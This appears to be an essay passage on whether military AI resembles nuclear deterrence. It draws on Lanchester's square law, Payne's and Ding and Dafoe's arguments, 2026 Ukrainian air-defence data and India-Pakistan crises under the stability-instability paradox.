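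Waltz preferred to cite the countries that had stopped building up once they could deter an attack. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the former French president, said that France fixed its security at the level its deterrent required, regardless of how the strategic situation developed elsewhere. Britain and China also kept small forces. But none of the three could have afforded to threaten the Soviet arsenal, so their restraint may have owed as much to limited money as to the logic of deterrence. China has since become a weaker example. Forsyth credited it with about 260 warheads in 2017, and by 2024 the US Defense Department estimated that it had more than 600.

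Krieger and Roth trace a long disagreement between Waltz and John Mearsheimer, another leading theorist of great-power competition, to this question. Waltz came to believe that nuclear weapons make conquest so unprofitable that their owners are absolutely secure. Mearsheimer was less sure, so he expected states to keep seeking advantages over one another.

### What a small edge does in a battle

A simple model illustrates how differently a relative contest can work. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for a battle in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Each side then loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are still shooting and how effective each of them is. If A and B are the numbers of units left on the two sides, and a and b are their effectiveness,

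dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

The quantity aA² − bB² therefore stays constant during the battle, because the losses on the two sides cancel out of it, a result known as Lanchester's square law.

Suppose that both sides start with 100 units and that A's are 20 per cent more effective, so that a is 1.2 and b is 1. The constant is 1.2 × 100² − 100², or 2,000. When B has no units left, 1.2A² must equal 2,000, so A has destroyed B's whole force and still has about 41 of its own units. A's advantage grows during the battle because each unit that B loses is one fewer firing at A.

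In McNamara's table, by contrast, delivering 480 warheads instead of 400 would kill only about another two per cent of the Soviet population. The extra warheads would not save any American city from Soviet retaliation.

Lanchester's law is an illustration, not a forecast, because real armies retreat, hide, bring up reserves and run out of ammunition. If the units paired off in duels instead of concentrating their fire, the same 20 per cent edge would leave A with about 17 units, not 41. The square law also gives quantity more weight than quality because it squares numbers but not quality. B could cancel A's advantage by bringing about 10 per cent more units.

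### Payne's best algorithm

Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, makes the clearest argument that the military value of AI, like that of battleships and fighter aircraft, depends on its being better than the opponent's. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Payne (2018) argues that the most important distinction will be between the best algorithm and all the rest. Other things being equal, he expects better AI to defeat inferior AI comprehensively, because slight gains in the speed and accuracy of decisions can lead to dominance on the battlefield. A crude nuclear arsenal such as North Korea's, he observes, can deter far more sophisticated opponents, which a crude air-combat program could not do.

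Brodie's distinction explains why. Much military AI has to fight its like. A program that steers a drone competes against one that steers an interceptor, and software that searches for a way into a network competes against software that watches for intruders. How good each system needs to be therefore depends on how good its rival is.

Payne's argument depends heavily on the condition "other things being equal", however. An algorithm relies on sensors, engines and explosives, and a country with inferior software may have more of all three. In Lanchester's model, 10 per cent more drones would offset software that made each enemy drone 20 per cent better. Payne gives no estimate of how a margin in software converts into results in battle. His most concrete example is a program that outperformed an experienced pilot in simulated air combat, which leaves out factories, fuel and supply lines.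 His claim is most convincing where similar machines meet directly and there is no time for a human to intervene, and much less convincing in a long war of attrition.

### Whether a lead in AI lasts

Even a decisive advantage matters only while it lasts. A leader's advantage could shrink if the technology stops yielding useful gains or if rivals acquire it. It could also grow if better AI helps to build still better AI.

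Some uses of AI should reach a ceiling. A program that schedules aircraft maintenance has no opponent, and once its schedules are nearly perfect, a more intelligent program adds little. Contests can have a ceiling too. Payne mentions poker as a game that AI has learned to win. Two-player poker has what game theorists call an equilibrium strategy, and a player who follows it cannot expect to lose in the long run. That level of play is sufficient, because additional intelligence gives an opponent no advantage against it. Researchers essentially solved one simple version of two-player poker in 2015.

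Unlike poker players, combatants do not start with equal chances, and they can change the rules by jamming a frequency, painting a decoy or opening a second front. A recognition program that identifies 99 per cent of last year's tanks may have reached saturation at that task and still fail against this year's camouflage. Saturation is therefore more likely in support work than in combat.

Payne gives reasons to expect both fast and slow diffusion. Companies and universities do much of the research on AI, and they publish results to attract money and attention. No secret state programme controls the field as the Manhattan Project controlled work on the atomic bomb. But Payne also saw scarce expertise and other technical barriers, and expected the gains to go mainly to the United States, Europe "and perhaps China". Chinese companies now build some of the world's strongest models, so the "perhaps"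 is out of date, and their progress is evidence for faster diffusion among the largest powers.

The value of a short lead depends on how quickly an armed force can use it. If the leading force needs a new aircraft to exploit its software, a rival may well catch up during the years of development. If it only has to update drones already in the field, a lead of a few months could decide a campaign. A rival that copies or steals the software may still lack the chips to run it or the data to adapt it.

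Payne raises the possibility that a marginal advantage will accelerate. The leader pulls away only if its rate of improvement rises as its AI improves, as it would if each generation of AI sped up research by more than the last. If two countries' AI compounds at the same percentage rate, a 20 per cent lead stays at 20 per cent, and the follower stays the same number of months behind. Claims that superintelligence would give one state a permanent lead depend on the leader's rate of improvement rising in this way.

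Payne's argument about battle requires only a constant edge. In Lanchester's model, a side with a steady 20 per cent advantage wins every otherwise evenly matched engagement. Diffusion is a more serious difficulty for him. If it narrows the gap to 2 per cent, the stronger side still wins in the model, with 14 per cent of its force left, but weather or a badly placed supply depot could easily reverse the result.

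Payne also does not assume that the leading country will keep its lead. A country may perfect one approach to AI only for a rival to overtake it with another, although he allows that a sufficiently advanced leader might prevent this.

### Whether any level of AI is enough for defence

A state that relies on AI to defend its territory or its networks probably can't set a fixed level of capability that is enough. McNamara could estimate how much was enough by counting Soviet cities, and the count hardly changed from year to year. How good a defender's intrusion detection must be depends on how good the intruders are, which the defender has to reassess each year. Payne thinks the problem is worse, because he expects AI to favour the attacker, who has the initiative.

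A nuclear-armed state is in a better position because it can deter attack without winning the contest between algorithms. It only needs AI, or some other means, good enough to keep some retaliatory weapons hidden and usable. That threshold also rises as the rival gets better at searching, but a state that falls slightly short still has a few warheads left, and if Waltz is right, a few are enough. Payne accepts that a nuclear deterrent would reduce the danger from a power that threatened to dominate through AI, unless that power's AI wholly prevented retaliation. North Korea can therefore be hard to attack even if its algorithms are far worse than the world's second best.

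States without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector have no such floor. Payne expects those that fall behind in AI to face a familiar choice between allying against the leading AI powers, which their technical inferiority would make difficult, and siding with them.

### What an AI race would be about

The word *race* fits AI that fights other AI better than it fits a force built only to retaliate. A country with the second-largest nuclear arsenal, or even the ninth-largest, can still deter the country with the largest, but a country with the second-best drone fleet may lose all of it in a fight with the best. Governments that fear falling behind in military AI are therefore not simply repeating the mistake that Jervis saw in the nuclear arms race, when officials compared numbers that no longer mattered. Giscard could say that France based its nuclear forces on its own needs, whatever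 other countries did, but no defence minister could truthfully say the same about the software in an air-defence system.

Talk of a single AI race is also misleading because it suggests one contest with one prize. A state may fall behind in autonomous aircraft without being in more danger of invasion, because it can still destroy the invader's cities. Another may have the best language models but too few factories to supply its army with drones. A warning that a country is losing the race is of little use to its government until someone specifies the mission and shows that the outcome depends on whose technology is better.

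Where the relative quality of AI systems decides the outcome, governments will find it hard to know who is ahead. Waltz thought one of the great merits of nuclear weapons was that they made the result of a war easy to predict. A leader who may lose two cities or ten does not need a precise estimate to be careful. Conventional strength is harder to judge, and Waltz quoted the sociologist Georg Simmel's remark that often only fighting reveals which side is stronger. In 1914 Germany and France each hoped for victory, although both believed their forces were about equal.

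Payne expects AI to make such judgements even harder. Uncertainty about whose AI is better could encourage brinkmanship and therefore miscalculation, particularly when several powers are competing and the technology is changing fast. The Lanchester example suggests that a small error could be enough to cause a serious miscalculation. If each of two equally matched governments overrated its own software by 20 per cent, both would expect to destroy the other's force and keep two-fifths of their own.

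## AI in conventional war and the possibility of victory

A government may misjudge how much better software will help it in a conventional war, but it can still plausibly hope to win, which it could not in an all-out nuclear war. AI helps armies do what they have always tried to do. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) describes three military uses: steering machines such as drones without constant human control, interpreting images and signals, and helping commanders direct a battle. *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (Davis, 2019) identifies speed and range as the main benefits. A force that understands the battlefield sooner can move before its opponent and strike from farther away.

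In Schelling's terms, AI in conventional war increases brute force rather than the power to hurt. A defender can use it to stop an invasion, which is deterrence by denial, and an invader can use it to break the defence, so one side can still win.

AI may also let states win wars while losing fewer soldiers. Payne expects the states most likely to field military AI to be the ones most averse to casualties. He thinks a government that used to stay out of wars for fear of losing soldiers might now enter one, but an aggressor looking for an easy gain might hold back because outsiders could intervene at less risk to themselves. He leaves the net effect open.

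### What guidance software adds to a drone

Jamming can cut a drone off from satellite navigation and from its operator. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reports in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

If each drone has a probability p of hitting its target, an army needs on average 1/p drones for each hit, which is five drones at 20 per cent and two and a half at 40 per cent. Software that doubled the hit rate would therefore produce as many extra hits as a second drone factory of the same size. This gain is large, but it is similar in kind to the gain from earlier improvements in gunsights.

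It is hard to tell from official counts how much AI has raised hit rates in Ukraine, because Ukrainian officials classify Russian drones by engine, not by software. Accuracy can also improve without AI. Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and the researchers cited in Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) credit satellite-related upgrades.

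### The air war over Ukraine in 2026

The contest between long-range drones and air defence changed direction at least twice within the year. Texty's *A war of drones* describes how Russia expanded production until it launched 2,500 drones in one week of May. Ukraine responded with interceptor drones, which it had tried in combat in 2025 and now used on a large scale. By May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones, and Russian launches then fell noticeably.

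Russia responded with a faster, jet-powered drone. It launched about 350 of these in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine began to intercept a smaller share of the drones sent against it. In September Ukraine intercepted only about 55 per cent of 2,730 jet drones. By early December its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80 per cent, according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). F-16 fighters accounted for 40 per cent of the jet drones shot down, but Drapatyi said their missiles were in short supply. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Russia plans to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target.

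Ballistic missiles are much harder to stop. NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports 26 interceptions between September and November. The monthly drone total below is from Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026), and the weekly figure is from Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026).

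| Russian weapon | Period (2026) | Share intercepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shahed-type drones | Early December | 95–100% | Fenbert |
| Jet-powered drones | September | 55% | Fenbert |
| Jet-powered drones | 22–28 November | 77% | Vivdych |
| Jet-powered drones | Early December | 80% | Fenbert |
| All long-range drones | November | 82% | Owl Insight |
| Ballistic and hypersonic missiles | September–November | 8% | NV |

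These rates are based largely on reports by the Ukrainian armed forces, which have an interest in showing that their defences work. The totals also include decoys, which carry little or no explosive.

### Hurting a country without beating its army

Long-range drones partly fit Schelling's description of nuclear weapons because they fly over the front line, allowing Russia to hurt Ukrainian civilians without first defeating the Ukrainian army. Russian strikes killed 534 civilians in October 2026, according to h.ua's *83% російських БпЛА знешкоджено за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). The United Nations put that month's civilian death toll 95 per cent higher than a year earlier, Fenbert writes, and 2026 has been the deadliest year for Ukrainian civilians since 2022.

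It is still far from the punishment McNamara's officials had in mind, which meant killing at least a fifth of the population. At October's rate, Russia would need more than 900 years to kill a fifth of a population of 30 million.

Explosive power explains less of this difference than one might expect. In November Ukraine failed to shoot down 1,137 of the 6,421 drones that Russia launched. If each of those had carried 100 kilograms of explosive and hit something, the formula for equivalent megatonnage implies that together they would have devastated about two-fifths as much area as the Hiroshima blast, because many small explosions cover more ground than one large explosion of the same total power. But the Hiroshima bomb killed tens of thousands of people within a day. When the damage is spread over a month and across a whole country, people have time to reach shelters, engineers can repair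 power stations, and the government can move its air defences. Jervis listed speed, which drone warfare lacks, among the properties that set nuclear weapons apart.

The ballistic missiles Russia fires at Ukraine are much like Hitler's V-2. Ukraine can hardly stop them, but they carry too little explosive, and Russia has too few of them, to ruin the country. A city can survive drone attacks if it stops 80 per cent of the drones, but the same interception rate against 400 one-megaton nuclear warheads would let 80 through, close to the number that McNamara expected to destroy half of Soviet industry.

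By early December 2026 the bombardment had not made Ukraine surrender, and opinion polls give little sign that it was about to. In October, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology asked Ukrainians what their country should do if Russian strikes left part of the population without electricity, heating and working sewers for periods of the winter. *Ukrainernes motstandsvilje holder seg høy* (Berger 2026) reports that 76 per cent wanted to continue armed resistance, though only 58 per cent did in the government-held east, and that 15 per cent would accept Russia's demands even if that meant defeat. In the same survey, 63 per cent were ready to endure the war for as long as necessary. *Despite intensified Russian attacks, 62% of Ukrainians ready to endure war* (Doluda 2026) gives nearly the same share for an earlier poll and notes that it had hardly changed since the summer, although jet-drone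 attacks had intensified over that period.

The survey probably overstates Ukrainians' endurance somewhat. It reached 828 people by telephone and left out those who had gone abroad since the invasion (Grushetskyi 2026, *Russian strikes on Ukraine, Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries*). Some of them presumably left because they could not bear the war. Even so, a majority that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that mass drone attack compels surrender. Most Ukrainians evidently think their country will be better off fighting on than giving in, which Jervis counted as a form of winning. Few would think so if refusing to concede meant losing every large city in an afternoon.

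### Cyberattack and biological weapons

A cyberattack could also hit banks, hospitals and power grids without the attacker first defeating an army. Davis expects AI to help attackers map networks and find weak points in them, and warns that attacks on a country's command systems could be catastrophic. But defenders can look for the same weak points and fix them.

Cyberattack is also hard to use as a threat. An attacker who proves that it can enter a network shows the victim where to look and may lose the capability as a result, whereas a hydrogen bomb works no matter how much the enemy knows about it. Engineers can also usually restore a network or a grid. The Kyiv pollsters described a winter of intermittent power, heat and sewerage, which is roughly what a successful campaign against the grid would cause, and three-quarters of those asked were willing to live through it.

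Biological weapons come closest to nuclear weapons in the number of people they could kill. A contagious disease can spread through a country whose army is undefeated, and the influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed tens of millions. If AI made such an agent easier to design or produce, more states might be able to do harm on a nuclear scale, but they would have trouble using that ability to deter anyone. Quarantine, vaccines and treatment can limit an epidemic during the weeks or months it takes to spread, and it may also reach the country that released it. Anthrax and other agents that do not pass easily between people are easier to aim, but the attacker has to deliver them over the target, past the same air defences that shoot down drones. A 1972 treaty also bans biological weapons, so a state that has them will normally hide them, and it cannot deter a rival with a weapon the rival does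 not know about. AI-assisted biological weapons could therefore be ruinous in war without giving either side the open, reliable threat of retaliation on which MAD depends.

### AI as the new electricity

Horowitz argues that AI is an enabler, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon. He expects its effect to depend more on how armed forces adopt it than on who invents it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first wanted its aircraft only to spot targets for battleships. The Japanese and American navies saw that a carrier could be a mobile airfield, and they gained far more from it.

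In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) develop the comparison with electricity into a theory. Economists call electricity a *general-purpose technology*, one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and yields its full benefit only when other technologies change to fit it. A factory owner who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came once owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories to suit. The first industrial dynamos date from the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

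Armed forces were just as slow. The French used searchlights against the Prussians besieging Paris in 1870, but radar, one of the most important military uses of electricity, did not play a large part in war until the 1940s. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

The theory also predicts that a general-purpose technology will favour countries with a broad civilian industry behind it. Ding and Dafoe test this by comparing Britain with Russia, which had a weak electrical industry. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two Russian armies had only twenty-five telephones, the Germans learned the Russians' marching orders from poorly protected messages, and 100,000 Russians were captured. To check that Russia was not simply bad at new technology, Ding and Dafoe also look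 at submarines, a narrower invention that does not affect the whole economy, and find Russia much closer to Britain. They conclude that the prediction holds. Horowitz had raised the possibility that commercial AI would spread quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces, though he also described a future in which it would not.

A weak state can protect itself with nuclear weapons even without a strong civilian nuclear industry. If Ding and Dafoe are right, it could not get the same protection from a few good AI algorithms.

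Their timetable is more doubtful. Counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, they suggest that the most consequential military effects of AI might not come until around the 2050s, and they criticise Payne for expecting significant effects in the short to medium term. They wrote in 2021, before large language models came into general use, and they rely on a single historical case. They also acknowledge evidence that newer technologies take less time to raise productivity. Ukraine moved interceptor drones from combat trials to mass use in about a year. The theory is about the combined effect of many uses, so this example doesn't refute it, and individual electrical devices such as the searchlight also spread quickly. But a country can lose a war because its enemy quickly adopts one application of AI, long before that enemy has reorganised its whole army around the technology.

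### No line to cross

One atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima in a morning, and Japan announced its surrender nine days later. An essay published by the Modern War Institute at West Point contrasts these immediate, obvious effects with those of AI, which may take years to spread through an economy and an army. The Soviet Union's 1949 nuclear test was secret, but American and British aircraft caught radioactive particles from it on paper filters. According to the essay, similar evidence is unlikely to reveal when a rival's AI has crossed a critical threshold.

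A clear line also separates using a nuclear weapon from not using one. Payne points out that even firing a small one at empty desert would be a momentous decision, because a strong taboo has grown up around any nuclear use. Governments on both sides of a war can therefore recognise this limit during the fighting without negotiating it.

AI has no threshold as clear as the first use of a nuclear weapon. If an operator chooses a target and software steers the drone for the final few hundred metres after jamming breaks the link, it is unclear whether the attacker has used an AI weapon, and the people under attack could not find out. Payne observes that AI is not a clearly bounded category and that its uses range from supply and personnel management to nuclear forces, so there will be no simple division between states that have it and states that do not. A promise not to be the first to use AI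 would therefore be almost meaningless, whereas the world would know if a government broke a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. AI enters a war through software updates, and no single update is likely to make a leader stop and reconsider, as the prospect of the first nuclear explosion does.

### Whether AI favours the attacker

Payne argues that nuclear weapons strongly favour the defender, provided the weapons can survive a first strike, whereas AI should favour the attacker. One of his reasons is that the attacker has the initiative, which might be enough to overwhelm the defence once the technology is mature. The other is that machines lack the attachment that usually makes an army fight hardest for its own country. People value what they already have more than what they might gain, and they take greater risks to avoid a loss.

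The contrast mixes two meanings of defence, deterring an attack and stopping one. Nuclear weapons protect a state by threatening punishment, and AI could make tank columns easier or harder to stop without changing that threat.

The evidence on who wins the fighting is mixed. The air war of 2026 partly supports Payne's point about initiative. Russia chose when to introduce jet drones, and Texty blames Ukraine's leaders for failing to foresee them. But this advantage did not overwhelm Ukraine's defence, which raised its interception rate from 55 to 80 per cent in about ten weeks. Horowitz notes that the machine gun helped the attacker when only one side had it, but when both sides had it, it and barbed wire helped produce the stalemate of the First World War. AI may follow the same pattern.

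Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, regards tracking moving targets as a major military application of AI. Software can now combine data from satellites, drones and hacked phones to follow ships, aircraft and missile launchers that used to survive by moving. This helps anyone who wants to strike first at such targets. On land, however, the invader has to move while the defender can dig in and wait, so better tracking could make conquest harder. Bracken also expects rivals to copy or counter each improvement before long.

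Payne's psychological argument is weaker. Drones may have no attachment to territory, but governments and citizens still decide whether a country goes on fighting, and the Kyiv survey suggests that Ukrainians are as attached to what they have as he would expect human defenders to be. The argument would matter more if governments let machines make that decision. In 2019, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* called the effect of AI on attack and defence one of the most important open questions about the technology, and the war in Ukraine has not settled it.

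### Which tests AI passes

AI does not make punishment unavoidable in conventional war, because a society can survive the damage from drones and cyberattacks and can prevent much of it. Biological weapons might do enough harm, but a state could not reliably threaten to inflict it.

The ability to hurt comes closer to meeting the condition of mutuality, since both sides can have it at once. Ukraine attacks the Russian interior much as Russia attacks Ukraine, with most of its drones aimed at industrial and economic targets. According to Russian defence ministry reports tallied in Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026), Russian forces shot down an average of 118 Ukrainian drones a day at the start of 2026 and 537 a day in November. The ministry does not publish how many got through. This shared ability has not made either government more cautious. In the October survey,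 80 per cent of Ukrainians wanted to keep striking Russian oil refineries until Russia committed to ending its own attacks, even if the United States threatened to cut its support.

No advantage in this contest has lasted long enough to meet the durability condition. MAD lasted through decades of expensive efforts to escape it, although Long thinks it came close to ending in the 1980s. Ukraine's advantage in the spring of 2026 lasted until the summer, and Russia's began to shrink in the autumn.

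Deterrence also depends on what leaders believe. Many leaders believe that AI matters enormously, but their view of it is nearly the opposite of the nuclear lesson, which Reagan and Gorbachev stated in 1985 when they agreed that nobody could win a nuclear war. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world".

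## The stability-instability paradox and fighting below the nuclear threshold

Whoever leads in AI will still have rivals with nuclear weapons. Even if that lead cannot help a state conquer such a rival, it could help in a border clash or a drone raid, and nuclear weapons may make these smaller fights more tempting. Strategists call this the *stability-instability paradox*, in which states feel safer fighting at lower levels the less likely nuclear escalation seems. AI could make limited attacks cheaper and change the chance that they end in nuclear war.

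### Snyder's paradox and Jervis's objection

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder set out the paradox in 1965. If neither side can disarm the other with a first strike, and both know it, neither has much reason to start a nuclear war. But a government that feels sure of this also has less to fear from sending tanks across a border. Snyder also saw a case for the opposite. Two states that feel safe from a disarming strike might be more willing to use a few nuclear weapons in a local war, and fear of such gradual escalation could keep the local war from starting.

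American officials worried most about Western Europe. In 1955, NATO had fewer than 25 effective divisions, while the Soviet Union had 28 to 30 in Eastern Europe and another 60 to 70 in its own western regions (Kapur 2005, *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*). Washington relied on nuclear threats to make up the difference. As Soviet weapons became able to destroy American cities, it grew harder to believe that a president would start a nuclear war to save Germany.

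NATO responded by deliberately making escalation more likely. American ground troops served as a trip wire, so that an invasion would involve the United States from the start. NATO placed tactical nuclear weapons where an advancing Soviet army would either attack them or provoke their use. American planners also prepared limited nuclear strikes that spared most Soviet targets, because a president might conceivably order those. Kapur reads the absence of a Soviet invasion as a sign that these measures worked, though it would be equally consistent with the Soviet Union never having meant to invade.

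In Gavin's roundtable, Glaser corrects a common misreading of the paradox. The paradox is that among nuclear-armed states, conventional war is more likely where nuclear escalation is less likely, not that nuclear weapons make conventional war more likely than it would be in a world without them.

Jervis accepted this logic but rejected the extreme version, in which the risk of escalation is zero and nuclear weapons have no effect on conventional war. The risk is never zero, because a government might launch a limited nuclear attack on purpose or fire a few weapons by accident, even when neither side feels pressed to strike first. Nuclear war would be so destructive that even a small chance of it strongly deters attack. Cold War analysts who overlooked this had used the paradox to argue for regaining nuclear superiority and for a large build-up of NATO's conventional forces. Jervis held that,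 while escalation remains possible, the ability to stop an attack at a lower level is "neither necessary nor terribly helpful". Glaser thinks he may have gone a bit too far, since conventional defences can be more useful than that.

### What cheaper fighting does to the calculation

A simple model has room for both Snyder's argument and Jervis's. Suppose that a state is considering a limited attack on a nuclear-armed rival. It expects to gain G and to pay a fighting cost C in soldiers, equipment and lost trade. With probability p the fighting leads to a nuclear war, which would cost it L. The attack is worthwhile if

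G − C > p × L

so the highest risk of escalation the state will tolerate is (G − C)/L.

Suppose a state would gain 10 from an attack and lose 10,000 in a nuclear war. With a fighting cost of 8, it will tolerate a nuclear risk of up to 2/10,000, or 0.02 per cent. If AI cuts the fighting cost to 4, the tolerable risk triples to 0.06 per cent, because the attack was barely worthwhile to begin with. Halving the cost again, to 2, raises the limit only to 0.08 per cent.

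AI might also make escalation more likely, for instance by speeding up the fighting. The table shows how this can cancel the first effect.

| Situation | Gain minus fighting cost | Risk of nuclear war | Expected nuclear loss | Does the state attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly fighting | 2 | 0.04% | 4 | No |
| AI makes fighting cheaper | 6 | 0.04% | 4 | Yes |
| AI makes fighting cheaper and escalation likelier | 6 | 0.08% | 8 | No |

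In the last row, AI strengthens deterrence, much as NATO's trip wire did. The model reflects Jervis's point by capping the risk of nuclear war that the state will accept. Even if machines meant the state lost nothing in the fighting itself, it would accept a risk of at most 0.1 per cent, so a 0.2 per cent chance of nuclear war would still deter it.

The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out the difference between the real risk and the risk a leader perceives. Only the perceived risk can deter a leader. If a leader puts the risk at 0.03 per cent when it is really 0.3 per cent, the attack looks worthwhile, even though its expected nuclear loss of 30 exceeds its net gain of 6.

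### Provocation under nuclear protection

Kapur argues that the paradox cannot explain the violence between India and Pakistan in the years after both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The Soviet Union, which might have wanted to move the borders in Cold War Europe, also had the stronger army, whereas Pakistan, the dissatisfied state in South Asia, is weaker than India. If nuclear escalation were very unlikely, India could answer any incursion with its full conventional strength, so Pakistan would have good reason not to attempt one.

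In 1999, Pakistani troops near Kargil crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front. More than 1,000 people died in the battles that followed, but India did not strike back across the line.

Kapur argues that nuclear danger protects the state that provokes. A small incursion is unlikely to bring immediate nuclear retaliation, but a full-scale war might, so India holds back from one. The danger also brings in foreign mediators, who may get Pakistan a better settlement than it could win alone.

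To capture this, the model needs another term. Let q be the chance that the victim responds with a full-scale conventional war, and D the attacker's loss if it is defeated in that war. The attack is then worthwhile if G − C > qD + pL. Suppose the net gain, G − C, is 6 and D is 100. If India would respond in full one time in five, the expected loss from conventional war is 20, and the attack is not worthwhile however small the nuclear risk. If fear of nuclear war cuts that chance to one in fifty, the expected loss is 2, and the attack is worthwhile as long as the nuclear risk stays below 0.04 per cent. Kapur accepts that fear of nuclear war encourages attacks only up to a point, because nobody would risk even a small incursion that was likely to bring immediate nuclear use.

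If he is right, AI that makes a large war more dangerous could encourage a weaker state to launch small attacks. But AI could also give the stronger state precise ways to retaliate without invading, which would make such attacks riskier for the weaker state again.

India has since found such ways, with or without AI. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* lists Indian raids across the Line of Control in 2016, an airstrike on undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019 and a much wider campaign in 2025. Kapur was explaining Indian restraint, which has since weakened. If India now believes it can strike Pakistan without starting a nuclear war, its behavior fits Snyder's original argument better.

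### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) tests whether the absence of a crew explains the difference.

He recruited 28 people with military experience, divided them into seven teams and gave each team half an hour to plan a response to a fictional incident. In the scenario, Katunia, which has a territorial dispute with an American ally called Dakastan, shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. In four of the games, the aircraft was a remotely piloted Predator drone. In the other three, it was a crewed MC-12, and all four people on board died. The two versions were otherwise identical,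 and players were randomly assigned to one of them.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and an army colonel on one of them said that the gloves were off. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended strikes, and the consensus on one was that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Several players on the drone teams worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, so the teams proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force.

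Seven games are very few, but the split is unlikely to be an accident. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams that chose strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who picked one of five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

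The players were all on the American side, faced no opposing team that could retaliate, and were planning a response to the loss of their own drone. The games therefore do not show how people react when a drone attacks them, and a drone attack can kill as many people as an attack by a crewed aircraft.

Human pilots flew the drones remotely in every version, so none involved AI. The restraint came from having no people on board, so it should carry over to aircraft flown by software. But autonomy could create a new kind of dispute, because when an AI-controlled aircraft crosses a border, the other side has to guess whether a government ordered the flight or the software made a mistake. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests an agreement for sharing information about such systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea.

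Restraint after a loss can also make the next incident more likely. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that a state may be readier to shoot down drones if it expects no serious retaliation. Leaders may also send aircraft more often when no pilots are at risk, which *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's report of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, describes as moral hazard. *Game of Drones*, an earlier version of the research, summed up the combined effect as more frequent conflict at lower intensity.

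Whether clashes that are more frequent but individually less likely to escalate are safer overall depends on the size of each change. If drones halved the chance that any one clash would end in nuclear war but made clashes five times as frequent, the total risk would be about two and a half times as high.

### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and the two countries fought until a ceasefire on 10 May. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) counts this as only the third case of direct, serious and deadly fighting between two nuclear-armed states, after the Sino-Soviet clashes of 1969 and the Kargil war.

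The conflict was the first in which India and Pakistan each used drones to damage the other. India also fired cruise missiles at Pakistan for the first time, and Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India. There is no evidence that either side sent crewed aircraft into the other's airspace, apparently because each feared the other's air defences. India still seems to have lost several jets over its own territory on the first day. Fewer than 200 people died, many of them along the Line of Control, where the armies fought at close range.

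Drones gave Pakistan a way to respond without risking pilots. The Cipher Brief's *Here's Why the Next Clash Between India and Pakistan Could Be Even More Dangerous* explains that Pakistan wanted to hit Indian air bases but knew that India had new Russian-made S-400 air defences. *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, from NBR, an American institute for research on Asia, reports that Pakistan sent drones against bases in 15 places on the night of 7 May. The next day India used drones against Pakistani radars, and Pakistan fired drones and missiles at 36 places.

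The drone attacks did little visible damage and did not end the exchange. On the night of 9–10 May, India fired cruise missiles at eleven Pakistani air bases. The drones gave both governments more ways to retaliate before resorting to the most dangerous ones, but the fighting still escalated from strikes on alleged terrorist camps to strikes on major air bases in three days.

McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, interviewed 30 experts and former diplomats and officers from the two countries. She concludes that both sides took greater risks with conventional forces because they thought they could control escalation and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first. This is almost exactly the paradox Snyder described. However, the interviews took place after the crisis had ended safely, and people who have just survived a risk tend to remember it as manageable.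 According to the Stimson Center's account, each side was sometimes surprised by the other's actions and probably mistook some responses meant as proportionate for escalation.

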